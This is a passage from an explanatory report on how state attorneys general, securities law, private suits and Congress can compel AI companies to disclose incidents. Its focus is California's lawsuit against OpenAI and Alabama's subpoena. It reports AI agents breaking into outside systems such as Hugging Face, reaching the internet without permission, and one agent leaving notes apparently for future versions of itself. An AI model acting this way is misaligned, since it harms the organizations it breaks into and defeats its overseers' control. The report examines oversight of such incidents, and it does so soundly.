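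The total doesn't show how dangerous the incidents were. An agent that opened a forbidden web page and an agent that broke into a hospital's records could each count as one loss of control. OpenAI might have kept quiet about 50 trivial events, or about several that were worse than the ones it announced.

The state alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the details that would settle the question. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta also accused OpenAI of obstructing his investigation.

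This is only one side's account. Companies often negotiate over the scope of a subpoena and hand over documents in batches, and 47 days isn't long for an investigation of this size. Still, OpenAI had evidently counted the incidents, so it should have been able to provide a short description of each one fairly quickly.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the company as saying it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misalignment. OpenAI also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

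OpenAI is right that its rivals had similar break-ins, and some of its disclosures were unusually detailed. But in its published answer, OpenAI neither disputes the number of incidents nor explains why most of them stayed private. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

Six days after suing OpenAI, Bonta wrote in his weekly newsletter that the company had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A lawsuit by an attorney general also puts public pressure on the company, whatever the court decides.

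### What a subpoena can reach

Alabama demanded documents about the attack before California did. Its Attorney General issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) on August 20 as part of an investigation into deceptive trade practices, and the subpoena gives a good idea of how much a state can ask for.

Alabama ordered OpenAI to name everyone involved in the attack or in the tests that led to it, and to hand over every document about either, including earlier drafts. It also asked for all documents about any other break-in by an OpenAI model. If a document no longer existed, OpenAI had to say who destroyed it, when and why. The company could withhold legally privileged material but had to list it. Whoever prepared the response had to swear that the search was thorough and that nobody had concealed or falsified anything.

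Alabama also told OpenAI to name every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. The demand could lead investigators to witnesses journalists would not find, but it also requires the company to list its internal critics, some of whom may have wanted to stay anonymous.

Reuters reported in July that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself. In one of its questions to OpenAI, Alabama quoted the report and demanded everything the company had on such incidents.

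| | Journalist | Watchdog | Attorney general with a subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can compel | Nothing | Nothing | Documents, written answers and sworn statements |
| Where they get information | Sources, leaks and public records | Published policies and system cards | The company's own files |
| Speed in 2026 | Google confirmed its break-ins the day The Wall Street Journal reported them | The Midas Project's first accusation appeared five days after the model's release | Alabama gave OpenAI 25 days to respond |
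| Who sees the result | Everyone | Everyone | State lawyers, and the public if the state publishes it or goes to court |

The table makes journalists look faster than they were, because Google's incidents were about four months old when the newspaper reported them. Unlike a reporter, an attorney general can start investigating on a suspicion, without a source who is willing to talk. But a company can resist a subpoena for months, and the dispute may end up in court.

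The total of more than 80 illustrates what legal power can add. Journalists and outside researchers had uncovered individual incidents, but only OpenAI could say how many there were, and it gave the number to an official who was investigating the company. The public learned the number because Bonta sued, and it might have stayed in his files if he had settled privately.

### Consumer protection law in other states

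State attorneys general had been preparing to use general laws against AI companies. Their national association published an analysis in February 2025 that identified consumer protection laws as a primary tool, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, accusing the company of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Later that month, 42 states sent OpenAI a subpoena on topics including its advertising, its treatment of children, and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear (eWeek, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). By November, at least eight states were suing the company over harm to ChatGPT's users.

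These cases are mostly about a product people already use, not dangerous capabilities in unreleased models. But Florida's case could matter for both, because the state's consumer protection law can make executives personally liable if they directed deceptive practices or knowingly allowed them. A manager who expects to leave before a secret comes out has little reason to fear a fine on the company, but could still be personally liable after leaving.

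The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that this power could cover a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. The commission would not need a new AI statute, but it would have to be willing to act.

Laws against deception work best when a company has made a specific claim. If OpenAI had never described its monitoring, California would have had much less to call misleading. A company worried about such lawsuits can therefore protect itself by making its statements accurate or by saying less. Disclosure laws limit how little it can say, because they require a framework and a report on each major model. A prosecutor can then compare those documents with the company's conduct.

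The law is harder to apply when a company stays silent about a test result. Merken and Scarcella note that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if there has been no data breach, consumer harm or effect on investors.

### A lawsuit built on the companies' warnings

Private groups have also sued under the Unfair Competition Law. On November 12, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They want a halt rather than more disclosure, so the public might learn little about what the companies know even if the groups win.

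Much of the nonprofits' case consists of the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, who estimated a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly, and similar remarks by other executives. The nonprofits call the companies "frank" about the danger and use that frankness as a reason to shut down the companies' research. If courts accept this argument, company lawyers will probably advise executives to stop discussing catastrophe in public. It would be better to reserve the heaviest legal consequences for companies that knew of a danger and denied it.

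### What investors have to know

Securities law gives companies another reason to disclose. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires a listed company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The report must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company.

These rules have applied to Anthropic since it went public in November. They require companies to report much sooner than SB 53's 15-day deadline, and the reports are public. But the rules protect shareholders, and an event can be terrible for other people without being important to investors. eWeek reported that OpenAI's planned share offering could value the company at nearly $1 trillion. Damage of $1 billion would meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophe but equal only about 0.1% of that value. Lawsuits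 or lost customers could still make such an event material, though the company would be the first to judge whether it was.

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, were already publicly traded when their models broke into other companies' systems. Securities law did not lead Google to disclose its incidents before journalists revealed them, which suggests that Anthropic's listing won't force Anthropic to announce similar ones.

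Preparing to sell shares led Anthropic to publish an unusually blunt warning. The nonprofits quote its amended registration statement from November 10, in which the company said that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves if investors later complain that they weren't told of a risk. A general warning is useful, but it doesn't reveal what a particular model did in a test.

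### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

California also has a power over OpenAI that it lacks over most AI companies, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. According to a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation, a California charity holds its assets in trust, and the attorney general must make sure it uses them for their charitable purpose. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported that Bonta was already asking in January 2025 how OpenAI planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit.

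In October 2025 he agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring after the company accepted conditions. The nonprofit foundation kept control of the business, and its safety committee kept the power to halt a model's release.

The conditions mainly concerned who makes safety decisions rather than what the company tells the public. The power to stop releases also did not prevent the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were running in an internal test. But the arrangement gives Bonta a reason to hold the foundation responsible for safety, and he has named it as a defendant in the new lawsuit.

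### Letters and bills in Congress

Members of Congress first responded to the break-ins with letters. On August 7, two days after Meta confirmed its incident, Blunt Rochester (2026), a Democratic senator from Delaware, sent its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a long list of questions. She asked for a timeline with exact times, complete transcripts of the tests, and the date Meta had told the victim. She also asked whether any other Meta model had gained unauthorized access to outside systems and, if so, why the company hadn't disclosed it.

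Those were the right questions, since Meta's statement had been only a few sentences long. She gave the company a month to reply, only slightly longer than Alabama gave OpenAI, but companies don't have to answer a letter from a single senator. OpenAI, for example, had refused to tell Representative Pat Ryan whether it knew of other cases like the Hugging Face attack. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, and Democrats will control them from January as a result of the November elections.

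Blunt Rochester also called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. In September, Merken and Scarcella described two proposals that would partly achieve this.

One bill would make companies report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight, even if no harm resulted. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". SB 53 mostly requires reports only after death, injury or enormous damage. The proposed bill could have covered the agents that reached the internet without permission in May. How much the public learned would depend on whether officials published the reports.

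A Senate proposal would create a duty of care, requiring companies to take reasonable steps to prevent their systems from causing harm. The Commerce Secretary could demand evidence of those steps. The proposal is mainly meant to make companies act more safely, but this power could also make them more honest, because an official could check their claims before an accident. Bonta, relying on California's general laws, started asking questions only after an accident. The proposal's weakness is that companies and officials could spend years disputing what counts as "reasonable", as OpenAI and the Midas Project have disputed a single clause.

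Neither proposal had become law by mid-November, when Swenson reported that Congress had stopped short of regulating the technology. Even with Democrats in control, a federal law would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. He has encouraged AI companies to police themselves but has also said he is open to more guardrails. Any federal law could preempt state rules, including the ones OpenAI asked California to strengthen.

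There is no public sign that California has amended SB 53 since OpenAI's request. Governor Newsom's term ends in January and Scott Wiener is leaving for Congress, so others in Sacramento will have to decide whether the law should cover models in training and whether to accept OpenAI's definition of an incident.
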